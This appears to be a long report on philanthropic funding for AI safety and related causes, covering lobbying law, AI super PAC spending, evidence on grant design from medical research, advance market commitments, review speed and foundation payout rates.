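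The timing was also bad, because Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, in the middle of the withdrawal. Rachel Bronson, who led one of the grantees, told Inside Philanthropy that the withdrawal "will prove and is proving disruptive".

The gap that MacArthur's exit left in nuclear security funding was small by the standards of AI philanthropy. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) put it at about $5 million a year after 2023, allowing for new funders such as Longview. Toma thought that filling the gap would not be enough, because the field was underfunded even before MacArthur left.

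AI safety depends on Coefficient Giving even more than nuclear security depended on MacArthur. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is more than half of the philanthropic funding expected for 2026, and CSET depended almost entirely on it in 2023. Funding from the OpenAI Foundation would reduce this dependence, but a fall in OpenAI's share price could force the foundation to cut grants it wanted to keep.

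MacArthur's staff concluded that a funder should plan the end of a programme from the start and be clear about it with grantees. A foundation can also endow an organisation. At a 5% payout, a policy centre that spends $10 million a year needs an endowment of $200 million, a one-time payment equal to a fifth of a $1 billion annual budget. An endowed centre can criticise its founder without losing its income. It can also keep doing mediocre work for decades, so endowments suit organisations with a long record better than new ones.

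### What charities may spend on lobbying

US tax law treats charities very differently from the political groups that now compete over AI.

| Kind of organisation | Lobbying | Election campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | None in practice | None |
| Public charity under the general rule | No substantial part of its work | None |
| Public charity that chooses the spending limit | Up to $1 million a year, depending on its size | None |
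| Social welfare group, known as a 501(c)(4) | No limit | Allowed, but not as its main activity |
| Super PAC | Not its purpose | No limit, if it acts independently of candidates |

For a public charity that chooses the spending limit, the lobbying allowance is 20% of its first $500,000 of charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest. The allowance reaches its $1 million maximum at $17 million of charitable spending. Only a quarter of the allowance may pay for appeals to the public to contact lawmakers.

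The rule therefore favours small organisations. A charity that spends $75 million a year can put $1 million of it into lobbying, while fifty charities that spend $1.5 million each can put in $225,000 each, for a total of $11.25 million. A foundation can give general support to all fifty.

The legal limits on lobbying by charities apply to legislation, so a charity may comment on an agency's proposed rules as much as it likes. Answering a congressional committee's written request for advice does not count as lobbying either. Much of the detail of AI policy will be in agency rules and testing standards, and few of these restrictions apply to foundation money spent on that work.

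### Campaign spending in 2025 and 2026

The largest political spender on AI is Leading the Future, a super PAC whose network opposes stricter regulation. It raised $50.3 million in 2025, the news site NOTUS reported from its federal filing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz gave $12.5 million each. From January to March 2026, the group raised another $25.2 million and spent $13.4 million, leaving it with $51.1 million (Leading the Future, 2026). The often-quoted $125 million budget is the group's own figure.

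Groups that want stronger AI safeguards have raised much less. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a social welfare group that supports one super PAC backing Democrats and another backing Republicans. By the end of March, the Democratic PAC had spent roughly $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Filings later in the year show higher totals.

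| Super PAC | Raised | Spent | Figures up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $75.5 million | $24.4 million | 31 March 2026 |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (safeguards, backs Democrats) | $9.0 million | $8.9 million | Later in 2026 |
| Defending Our Values PAC (safeguards, backs Republicans) | $5.4 million | $2.3 million | Later in 2026 |

The first row comes from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and includes transfers to allied groups. Leading the Future had raised about five times as much as the other two combined, even though the figures for those two cover a longer period. Citation Needed, a news site that tracks the whole Leading the Future network, reports that the network has raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on 243 election expenditures.

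These totals leave out money that nobody has to report in detail. Leading the Future gave $5 million to Build American AI, a social welfare group that runs campaigns on the issue and does not have to name its donors. Public First Action, which has the same legal form, announced a $15 million project in July 2026 to win conservative support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026: *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

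Spending on direct lobbying is also uneven. Nvidia alone spent $4.97 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety's political arm spent $310,000. But companies do not all want the same laws, and Anthropic's gift makes an AI developer a major funder of the safeguards campaign.

A foundation cannot fund super PACs, which rules out part of one proposal to spend billions on media and politics. Its founders and their friends can still fund them with their own money. The Brockmans' $25 million contribution is more than twice what Horizon spent in its first three years.

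## How the form of a grant changes the research

Horizon pays a fellow's salary and lets the host office decide what the fellow works on. Most science funders pay for a project that the researcher has described in advance, and review the results a few years later. The same money can lead to different research under these two arrangements. The best evidence comes from American medicine, where two large funders have supported similar scientists on very different terms.

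### Howard Hughes investigators

The US National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, mostly funds specific projects for three to five years. A scientist whose project fails will struggle to renew the grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit, appoints scientists for at least five years and lets them change direction without asking permission. The institute's first review is lenient, and a scientist who loses the appointment still gets money to wind the work down.

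Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. Because the institute chooses people who are already doing well, the economists used each scientist's record to estimate the chance of an appointment, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the appointees. They then compared how the two groups' output changed after the appointments.

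The Howard Hughes scientists went on to publish about 39% more papers than the weighted comparison group, and about 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than the least successful paper of their earlier careers, and they moved into new subjects more readily. If the institute had merely picked rising stars, they should not have had more failures. Having more successes and more failures suggests that the scientists took larger risks.

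The weighting can adjust only for what is in a scientist's record, and the selection panel may have seen promise that the record did not show. Prestige also raises citations. Bob Grant's *The HHMI Bump* describes a later study of more than 3,600 papers that Howard Hughes investigators published just before their appointments. Other scientists cited these papers 12% more than expected, although the appointment could not have improved work already in print. The number of papers above a high citation count falls roughly with the square of that count, so 12% more citations would push about 25% more papers into the top 1%. If papers written after the appointment gained as much, prestige would explain about a quarter of the 96%.

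The funding is a bigger problem for a foundation that wants to copy the scheme, because a Howard Hughes appointment brought extra money as well as freedom. If an appointment doubled a laboratory's budget, the money alone might explain a doubling of top papers, in which case the freedom would have added nothing. The study is good evidence that money and freedom together work for accomplished biologists, but weaker evidence that a dollar does more good when it comes without conditions.

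### What one more grant adds

The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren measured the effect of ordinary NIH grants by comparing applicants who scored just above the funding cut-off with those who scored just below it. Winning a grant, worth about $1.7 million on average, led to only about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of roughly 7%.

A typical NIH grant appears far more productive than that. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reports that the median grant in one large dataset supported six papers within five years. The two figures cover different groups of grants, but the gap suggests that many of the six papers would have appeared without the grant. Scientists who narrowly missed a grant often found other money and continued their research.

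Jacob and Lefgren's figure therefore understates what research money achieves, but it is a fair guide to how much difference one funder makes when there are many others. AI safety is becoming a field with many funders. Applicants whom the OpenAI Foundation rejects can now try Coefficient Giving, Longview or the Survival and Flourishing Fund, or take a job at a company. A foundation that counts the papers its grantees publish will credit itself with work that others would have paid for, so it should ask applicants what they will do if it turns them down.

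Researchers who applied the same method to Chile's national science fund found that grants increased the number of publications but not their quality.

### How well reviewers choose

Panels of expert reviewers can recognise a good proposal but have trouble picking the best of several good ones. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis of about 130,000 funded NIH grants. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The link held among scientists with similar publication records and institutions, so the reviewers were not just rewarding famous names.

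Fang and colleagues analyzed only the 102,740 grants from the same data with scores in the best 20%, because the NIH now funds few applications below that level. Within this range, the score explained about 1% of the differences in citations. A grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

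The two results are compatible because research outcomes vary so much. The average grant in the full data earned 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% difference is about 44 citations, which is detectable across thousands of grants but almost impossible to see when a panel chooses between two.

Reviewers may be somewhat better than these numbers suggest. Lindner and Nakamura, who worked for the NIH's review centre, point out in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015) that the NIH funds very few poorly scored applications and picks those for particular reasons. Its staff also get applicants to fix the faults that reviewers find, so the funded project differs from the proposal that was scored. But Gigerenzer and colleagues cite studies showing that discussion makes members of one panel agree more with each other and less with other panels, as one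 would expect if much of a ranking is chance.

Fang and colleagues conclude that reviewers should identify the best 20% of proposals, then let a lottery or the funder's priorities decide among them. New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a lottery for its Explorer Grants. In the Alignment Project, where 101 shortlisted proposals competed for 60 places, reviewers could have funded the clearly strongest proposals, rejected the clearly weak ones and chosen among the rest by lottery. That would save expert time and, like a lottery for computing time, help show what the awards achieved.

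*Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) argues that a funder that ranks proposals by their average reviewer score will tend to reject novel ideas, because these seldom get consistently high ratings. This matters a lot in AI safety, where researchers disagree about which approaches could work at all. One remedy is to let each reviewer choose one proposal a year that the foundation will fund whatever the other reviewers think.

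### Large grants and small ones

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, asked whether a funder gets more from a few large grants or many small ones. They followed 374 Canadian researchers in three fields who received grants from the national science council in 2002, and fitted the curve

output = a × F^b

where F is the researcher's funding. If b is below 1, output grows more slowly than money. Splitting one grant between two equally able researchers then multiplies total output by 2^(1−b).

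| Field | b for papers | Change in papers if split | b for citations | Change in citations if split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal biology | 0.40 | +52% | 0.76 | +18% |
| Chemistry | 0.84 | +12% | 1.14 | −9% |
| Ecology and evolution | 0.39 | +53% | 0.73 | +21% |

In the notation used earlier, η equals 1 − b, so these figures are estimates of how fast the marginal return falls within one laboratory. The return falls slowly for citations, and none of the three values of b differs reliably from 1. The case for splitting grants is stronger when the outcome is the number of papers (except in chemistry) or rare successes. Fortin and Currie calculate that two small grants yielded 20% more high-impact papers than one grant twice the size.

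Funding explained at most 28% of the differences between researchers, and those whose grants grew in the following years did not, on average, publish more. The grants were small, however. Two researchers who split a grant will also do equally well only if the second is as good as the first, and a field with few experienced people, like AI safety, may not have that second researcher.

Later American work suggests that grants can also be too small. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* (Wahls, 2018) draws on two studies by NIH staff. The return on an extra dollar peaked when a lead scientist's total funding was about $400,000 a year. At half or twice that amount, it was 25% to 40% of the peak. A scientist's first standard grant yielded about five papers, and a third grant of the same size only about one more. Wahls proposes that the NIH give each funded scientist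 at least $200,000 and at most $800,000 a year, which he estimates would free enough money to fund about 10,500 more people. In 2017 the NIH announced a milder cap and dropped it within a month.

Research on team size fits the idea of a minimum. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reviews studies that put the critical mass of a research group at five to eight people and find no clear gain from growing beyond that. In Japan, by contrast, *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* found that the smallest grants led to the most new life science topics per yen, though a scientist with a larger grant started more in total.

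All of these studies count publications or citations, and none covers work that needs a large computing cluster. The $400,000 peak also reflects the low pay of doctoral students. Resolution's base grant implies $0.8 million to $1.5 million per staff-year, so a group of five would cost $4 million to $7.5 million a year. The studies' finding that a strong group's third grant does much less than its first probably still applies. Before a foundation adds to the $36 million that Redwood Research received from Coefficient Giving, it should look for a capable group that has no funding.

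Small grants take up a lot of staff time, however. A foundation that gave away $1 billion a year in grants of $400,000 would make 2,500 grants, or 125 for each of 20 officers. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich observes that wealthy donors want to be effective, to spend their money within their lifetimes and to keep their staff small, but can usually manage only two of the three. He recommends regranting, which means giving through organisations that choose grantees on a donor's behalf. Regranting lets a foundation reach hundreds of small groups, provided the intermediaries do not all consult the same few experts.

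### Paying for results

All the grants described so far pay researchers before the work is done, which economists call push funding. Pull funding pays only for a result. One form of it is the advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that meets a set standard. The largest philanthropic test of pull funding is a commitment of this kind for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in young children. Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, ran it. According to Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, the Gates Foundation, Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia and the United Kingdom launched it in 2007 with $1.5 billion.

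The promise was meant to solve what economists call a hold-up problem. A company must build a factory before it can sell a vaccine to poor countries. Once the factory is built, a large buyer can push the price down to little more than the cost of making each dose, and the company never recovers its investment. A company that expects this builds too little or nothing. If donors commit to a price before the company invests, it can go ahead.

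Each dose cost at most $3.50, the "tail price", for the length of the contract. Donors added another $3.50 for the first 21% of doses under each contract, so the company received $7 for each of those. At $3.50 a dose, the $1.5 billion subsidy could top up about 430 million doses, which is 21% of about two billion. Gavi reports that three manufacturers committed to supply more than 1.65 billion doses through 2029, which would use about $1.2 billion of the subsidy.

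Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, credit the programme with three vaccines, more than 150 million immunised children and an estimated 700,000 lives saved, but it is disputed how much of this would have happened without the commitment. Gavi's second evaluation found that countries adopted the vaccine faster than other vaccines, but that demand might have been high anyway because the disease was so common. In 2021, the consulting firm Dalberg found no evidence that the commitment had sped up the invention of new vaccines. The commitment did lead manufacturers to develop multi-dose vials, which take up less space in a clinic's refrigerator.

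The dispute affects the estimated cost per life saved. If the commitment deserves all the credit, its $1.5 billion subsidy comes to about $2,100 per life, excluding the $3.50 base price. If it caused a quarter of the benefit, each life cost $8,600, and if it caused a tenth, $21,000. To match the roughly $5,000 per life that GiveWell expects from its recent grants, the commitment must be responsible for at least 43% of the lives saved. It could plausibly have achieved that by speeding up adoption and increasing supply, but probably not by spurring the invention of the vaccines.

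The main critic of the contract is MSF Access Campaign (2020), the part of Médecins Sans Frontières that works on the price of medicines. It argues that the donors set the price without enough data on production costs, and that a lower price might have been enough. Over a decade, Pfizer and GSK cut their prices by only about 15%, and supply at times fell short of demand. Countries that become too rich for Gavi's support may be unable to afford the vaccine. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim, in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, see strong promise in the method but think it must be combined with other kinds of funding.

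Kremer, Levin and Snyder's *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2022) uses a model to show that the best contract design depends heavily on how close the product is to completion. A distant product needs a reward large enough to justify the research, while a nearly finished one needs terms that make the company build enough capacity. The commitment for pneumococcal vaccines was best placed to affect supply because the vaccines were nearly finished.

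AI tools for poor countries are in a similar position. Suppose a foundation promised 20 cents for each of the first 100 million patient visits handled by a clinical assistant, if a randomised trial first showed that the assistant reduced treatment failures. The supplier would have to agree to charge no more than 5 cents for each later visit. The promise would cost at most $20 million, and nothing if no tool passed. The tool at Penda would not have qualified on its trial results. A firm could still lose money trying to qualify, so the foundation would need to pay for the trials with ordinary grants.

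A funder would need to set the price more carefully than in the vaccine contract. The cost of matching a given AI model's performance has fallen so fast that a price set this year could be many times too high in two years. Suppliers could bid for the contract, or the payment could decrease on a schedule they know in advance. The method could also support defences against engineered pandemics, such as a commitment to buy germ-killing lamps.

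### Focused research organisations and institutes

Some work is too large for a university laboratory, too dull to advance an academic career and too unprofitable for a company. A focused research organisation is a nonprofit start-up created to do one such job, usually building a tool or a dataset, and then to close or hand the work over. It has a full-time team, often of 10 to 30 people, and a budget of tens of millions of dollars over about five years. The US nonprofit Convergent Research has set up several since 2021, including one that develops Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs.

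This form suits the set of nearly identical open models proposed earlier for safety research. The job needs a full-time team working to a common plan, which a university cannot easily hire on student stipends. A contract can easily specify the output in advance by listing the models, data and checkpoints to publish. The project would cost $34 million for one year, about as much as many focused research organisations spend in three or four years.

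Organisations set up to run for five years have little track record, because the first are only now reaching the end of their terms. A fixed closing date can drive away good staff in the final year, and it does not suit work that never finishes, such as updating safety tests as models improve.

Permanent institutes cost far more. Arc Institute, a biology institute in Palo Alto, gives its lead scientists eight years of flexible funding and employs central teams to build shared technology. It also trained and published Evo 2, an open model of DNA. FreakTakes, a blog on the history of research, cites an estimate that Arc spends about $150 million a year. One such institute would take 15% of a $1 billion annual budget. Endowing it at a 5% annual payout would cost $3 billion, three years of that budget.

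FreakTakes argues that a foundation should concentrate on a single young field. Its model is Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division from 1932. For roughly two decades, Weaver put about 80% of the division's budget into the field he named molecular biology. By 1965 the field had produced 18 Nobel laureates, 15 of whom had received Rockefeller money, on average about 20 years before their prize.

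The record is impressive, but famous successes are weak evidence of how often such bets succeed. Weaver's approach makes sense where returns are not yet diminishing. In a new subject, a tenth researcher may make the other nine more productive, so concentrated money can do more than scattered money. The mathematical theory of alignment may be at that stage. Testing models for dangerous abilities is past it, since several organisations and governments already do the work.

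### Matching the form to the use

Payment for results works when the funder can specify the result, check it easily and trust that nobody can meet the standard while missing its purpose. These conditions hold for a published dataset, a repaired software flaw, a delivered forecast or a number of GPU-hours. They can also hold for a theorem, since a proof checker can confirm the proof, but a person must still judge whether the theorem is useful for understanding real models.

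Prizes fail for most safety research. A prize for a high score on an honesty test would reward anyone who trained a model on that test. A prize also has to specify the result it rewards, and nobody can describe a discovery about how models deceive people without already having made most of it. For this kind of research, a foundation has to choose between funding projects and funding people.

The Howard Hughes evidence supports funding people rather than projects when the work is exploratory and the researchers have a record that a panel can judge. The charity now gives each new investigator about $11 million over seven years. Funding thirty AI safety researchers on those terms would cost about $330 million, or $47 million a year, which is less than 5% of a $1 billion annual budget. The researchers could drop a method when a new generation of models made it useless, without writing a new proposal.

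But funding people rather than projects makes early advantages grow. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a study in which scientists just above one competition's cut-off later received more than twice as much money as those just below it. They also report a natural experiment at Canada's health research agency, where 13.9% of men's applications and 9.2% of women's succeeded when reviewers judged the scientist, but the difference was not significant when they judged the proposed research. An AI foundation would also find that many promising researchers are too young to have a record. Project grants or one-year fellowships are a better start for them, and the longer appointments can follow.

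| Use | Form that fits best | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research: theory and new methods | Five to seven years of flexible money for people | The same well-known people win everything |
| Safety research: testing and monitoring | General support for independent groups, with a budget for upkeep | Groups grow past the point where more money helps |
| Open models | A focused research organisation with a list of things to publish | Nobody maintains the models after it closes |
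| Academic compute | Many small awards of GPU time, and a few large ones by review or lottery | Small awards are too small for some experiments |
| Access | Grants for trials, then payment for each person served | The price is too high, or the standard too easy |
| Policy capacity | Fellowships and, for proven centres, endowments | The funder's choice of people sets the direction |

### Review that takes a year

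A lead researcher spends 116 hours on average preparing a proposal for the US National Science Foundation, according to a survey that Gigerenzer and colleagues cite. If each of the Alignment Project's 800 or so applicants had spent that long, together they would have worked the equivalent of about 46 full-time years. The project saved most of that time by inviting only 101 of them to write full proposals. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that researchers spend up to 44% of their time writing applications and reports, and wait months or sometimes years for an answer from a federal agency.

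Such delays do more harm in AI, where the research question often changes within a year, than in fields where it stays the same. A scientist who applied in January 2026 for money to study Kimi K2.5, then a new open model, and waited nine or ten months would have started work around the time Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. Reviewers would have spent the summer judging a plan the scientist no longer wanted to carry out. The delay also gives companies an advantage, because their researchers can begin an experiment the afternoon they think of it.

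One answer is to decide faster. Coefficient Giving took 12 days to decide on funding for Tsimerman's institute. The Institute for Progress recommends giving more power to skilled programme officers, as the US defence research agency DARPA does. An officer who decides alone can fund an unusual idea that would get too low an average score from a panel. Officers can also fund their friends, so the foundation should record their reasons and have outsiders review a sample of decisions each year.

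The other answer is to review rarely and leave researchers free in between. A Howard Hughes investigator faces a long and demanding review only once every several years, and can change the whole plan at any time if a better question turns up. The review can therefore take six months without delaying experiments. A foundation could run both systems, with slowly reviewed appointments for proven researchers and small grants decided within two weeks for everyone else. Experiments on newly released models and most requests for computing time belong in the fast system. A $100,000 award that fails is a smaller loss than the months a panel would need to prevent it.

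## How fast a large foundation can spend well

Even a foundation that can approve a grant in two weeks needs to find enough good grants. The OpenAI Foundation approved grants worth 0.6% of its assets in eight months of 2026, while US law requires private foundations to spend about 5% of theirs each year. Whether this pace is careful or wasteful depends on how much more money charities and researchers could use each year, and on what the money would achieve if spent later.

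### How much money is coming

Most forecasts start from Nan Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy*, a May 2026 essay that put new giving at $37 billion to $100 billion a year. She counts $370 billion of assets: $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for its employees. For her lower figure, she chose a 10% payout because foundations pay out 5% to 9% and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction and lets them choose the recipients later. Her upper figure requires both companies to double in value and donors to pay out 15%.

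Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith he expected around $40 billion a year if donors spend as fast as Ransohoff assumes. This repeats her estimate, so it is not independent support for it. Berger also said Coefficient Giving has "basically no idea" how much of the money it will handle.

The sceptics mainly doubt the payout rate. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) quotes Nick Allardice, the head of GiveDirectly, who says the very rich usually give away about 1.2% of their assets a year. It also quotes the journalist Michael Kavate, who could think of almost no major billionaires besides MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney who had consistently given away 10% or more.

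| Assets | Paid out each year | Giving per year |
|---|---|---|
| $370 billion | 1.2% | $4.4 billion |
| $370 billion | 10% | $37 billion |
| $740 billion | 15% | $111 billion |

The highest figure is 25 times the lowest. Company values account for a factor of two and the payout rate accounts for the rest, so donors' decisions matter more than the stock market. Allardice's 1.2% describes people who still own their fortunes. The OpenAI Foundation's shares already belong to a charity and can't be taken back, but so far the foundation has given money away no faster than the billionaires.

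### The two companies' listings

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that it and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83, which comes to about $93.5 billion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the price opened at $111.50 and fell to $87.64 by the end of the third day. At that price, the company and its people have set aside or promised far more than Ransohoff assumed.

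| Source of money | Value at $87.64 a share | When it can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledges | $118 billion | Partly from spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The total is about $262 billion, compared with Ransohoff's figure of $150 billion for the founders and employees. Adding her $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation would bring the assets to $482 billion, and a 10% payout would be $48 billion a year.

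Not all of this money will reach charities soon, or at all. The Public Benefit Fund, a company Anthropic owns, may give money directly to groups of people rather than to nonprofits. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable. Employees can put their shares into donor-advised funds, which have no minimum payout. Fortune (2026) reports that these funds hold over $300 billion in the United States and pay out around a quarter of it each year.

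Anthropic's founders have little need to keep their shares to control the company, as founders often do. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that they jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share. Each founder can keep a say in how to cast those votes while holding just 2% of their ordinary shares.

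OpenAI is moving more slowly. It filed for a listing in June, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out 2026 because the company had too much to do on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The window is now 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). The OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), and has since paid out several hundred million. The foundation can therefore raise some cash without a listing, but raising $10 billion every year would be much harder.

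### The doubling of the NIH budget

The best-known case of very fast growth in research funding is that of the US National Institutes of Health. Congress raised its budget from about $14 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003, then kept it nearly flat while prices rose. According to *Be Careful What You Wish For* in Issues in Science and Technology, the extra money brought no obvious surge of high-quality research and made some existing problems worse, especially for younger scientists.

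The agency had to spend each year's budget within the year, so its staff were under pressure to move money quickly. Universities expanded their medical centres and hired young researchers whose salaries depended on winning grants. When the budget stopped growing, many more people were competing for the same money, and the share of applications that succeeded fell from about one in three to about one in five.

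A flat budget can feel like a cut. Suppose an agency makes four-year grants that each cost one unit a year. With a budget of 100 units, it can start 25 grants a year. Its budget then doubles to 200 over five years and stays there.

| Year | Budget | Already promised to older grants | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 1 | 115 | 75 | 40 |
| 3 | 152 | 107 | 45 |
| 5 | 200 | 134 | 66 |
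| 6 | 200 | 158 | 42 |

New grants fall by 36% in year 6, even though the budget has not changed, because the people hired in the good years start to apply for renewals at about the same time.

A foundation can avoid this trap because it does not depend on a yearly vote in Congress. If it sets aside each grant's full four-year cost at approval, the number of new grants in the example rises steadily from 25 to 50 and stays there. It also has to choose a level of spending it can keep up. Coefficient Giving described its $1 billion for GiveWell in 2026 as a one-off surge, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Such a warning lets charities buy supplies instead of hiring permanent staff they may have to dismiss.

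Who receives the money also matters. *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) points out that a research grant both produces knowledge and trains the researcher. Younger scientists have more years left to use that training, so a funder should prefer them to equally able older ones. This argument is stronger in AI safety because the field has many young researchers and few experienced ones. It is weaker for a funder who expects the decisive period for AI to end within a few years.

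### Higher pay and changes of subject

Some new research money only raises the pay of people who were already doing the work. The economist Austan Goolsbee showed in 1998 that US government research spending pushed up the wages of scientists and engineers, because most research money goes to salaries and the number of trained people grows slowly. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves could be 30% to 50% too high.

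The size of the effect depends on how many people higher pay attracts. If a 1% rise in pay brings in ε% more researchers, multiplying a field's payroll by k multiplies the number of researchers by k^(ε/(1+ε)), and the rest of the increase goes into higher pay.

| ε | Researchers after the payroll triples | Pay after the payroll triples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | 2.1 times as high |
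| 1 | 1.7 times as many | 1.7 times as high |
| 2 | 2.1 times as many | 1.4 times as high |

Philanthropic money for AI safety roughly tripled in 2026, but the table probably overstates the effect on pay. AI companies hire from the same pool and spend far more, so they largely set salaries. A foundation that pays the going rate can hire without raising pay across the market, but some of its hires will come from the companies' own safety teams. Spending on computing power avoids the problem, because far more chips are available to rent than any safety funder would need.

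Getting scientists to change subject is also expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science*, the economist Kyle Myers studied NIH calls for proposals on particular topics and found that it took a lot of money to move a scientist even a modest distance from their existing work. However, the targeted grants also attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

A foundation can fund good work faster on safety questions close to what researchers already do. The UK's Alignment Project funded economists who study incentives to work on the control of AI systems, a short step from their existing work. Paying a cell biologist to interpret neural networks would cost more and take longer. To spend quickly, a foundation should therefore look for established researchers whose methods already fit a safety problem, and write its calls for proposals in the terms those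 researchers use.

### How many grantmakers it takes

Coefficient Giving's technical safety team reportedly gave out $140 million with three investigators, or about $47 million each. At that rate, a foundation would need about 107 investigators to give out $5 billion. At $300,000 each per year, they would cost $32 million a year, less than 1% of the money they gave out. The difficulty is finding 107 people who can tell a promising safety proposal from a weak one, since most people who can are researchers the field also needs.

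The ratio improves with larger grants. Resolution's $160 million was more than the three investigators' total, and Coefficient Giving sent $1 billion to GiveWell in a single allocation. But a foundation that enlarges its grants just to save staff time will soon be giving strong groups third and fourth grants that achieve much less than the first.

An established organisation can grow quickly. Berger told Smith that by September 2026 Coefficient Giving had spent more than twice as much as in the whole of 2025. It had a decade of experience, existing grantees and a method for judging proposals. The OpenAI Foundation is building all of this while it gives money away.

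Recipients also need time to prepare. GiveDirectly estimates that it could absorb about $1 billion over the next 12 months, roughly four times the most it has given in a year. It sends money to people's phones, so it has to make sure they have one. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that GiveDirectly raised investment this year to build a supply chain for phones that cost about $15. If the new donors give less than expected, GiveDirectly will have spent little on preparing. A university that constructs a building in the hope of such donations takes a much bigger risk.

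### Whether $1 billion a year is too little

A few days after the OpenAI Foundation announced its target of at least $1 billion in March 2026, the online post *$1 billion is not enough* argued that the Foundation should spend tens of billions a year. The people who run OpenAI expect extremely powerful AI soon, so by their own beliefs they have little reason to save. The post proposed giving $10 billion in the first year and doubling the amount in each of the next three, for a total of $150 billion. The Foundation's year-end assets would just cover that if it could sell everything at the stated value.

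The author named recipients that could take large sums at once, including GiveWell, GiveDirectly and Coefficient Giving. In the meantime, the Foundation could build up its own staff, partly by hiring from the Gates Foundation and USAID, the US aid agency that the government dismantled in 2025.

One reader agreed that $1 billion looked unserious but thought giving away $10 billion productively was close to impossible. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving took many years to learn how to give away $1 billion a year. A new foundation cannot simply hire people with that skill, because its leaders may not recognise who has it. Very large sums also attract fraud and mediocre work. The reader worried most about this in AI safety, where it is hard to tell bad research from good.

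The author conceded much of this for safety and academic research, and retreated to the smaller claim that the Foundation could give at least $2 billion to $3 billion reasonably well straight away, because health and poverty programmes have experienced evaluators. It should also accept some waste, because losing 10% of $3 billion still leaves $2.7 billion for the recipients, nearly three times what they would get from $1 billion spent without waste.

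The evidence supports the smaller claim, but nobody in the exchange showed where $10 billion would go in the first year. GiveDirectly alone expects to be able to use another $1 billion, and Coefficient Giving lowered its funding bar in July so that it could fund more. Since March, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion has paid for some of GiveWell's best remaining projects, so another dollar given to GiveWell buys somewhat less than it did when the argument began.

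A new funder that gave $1 billion to safety research would add more than half to the $1.8 billion that philanthropists expected to give in 2026. The field would need many more reviewers and researchers to use the money well.

### Spending now or later

If a foundation waits to spend its money, the money can grow. At 5% a year, $1 billion becomes $1.63 billion in ten years, and by then funders should know more about which methods work. Waiting also gives the foundation time to hire good staff.

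The strongest reason to spend now is that the chance to influence AI may pass. Safety research does the most good while companies are still deciding how to build and test powerful systems, and a larger endowment will not help afterwards. Early grants also pay to train the people who will use later ones. Most of the Anthropic money will not be available before spring 2027, so a grant made this winter will compete with fewer others than the same grant would in 2029.

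The rule for dividing money between uses can also divide it between years. Each year counts as a separate use, whose returns fall as spending in that year rises. Let r be the yearly growth of the foundation's assets. Let δ (delta) be the rate at which a given amount of good loses value for each year that it has to wait, including the chance that the opportunity disappears. As before, η describes how steeply returns fall. For a foundation with no fixed closing date, the best payout rate is:

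payout = r − (r − δ)/η

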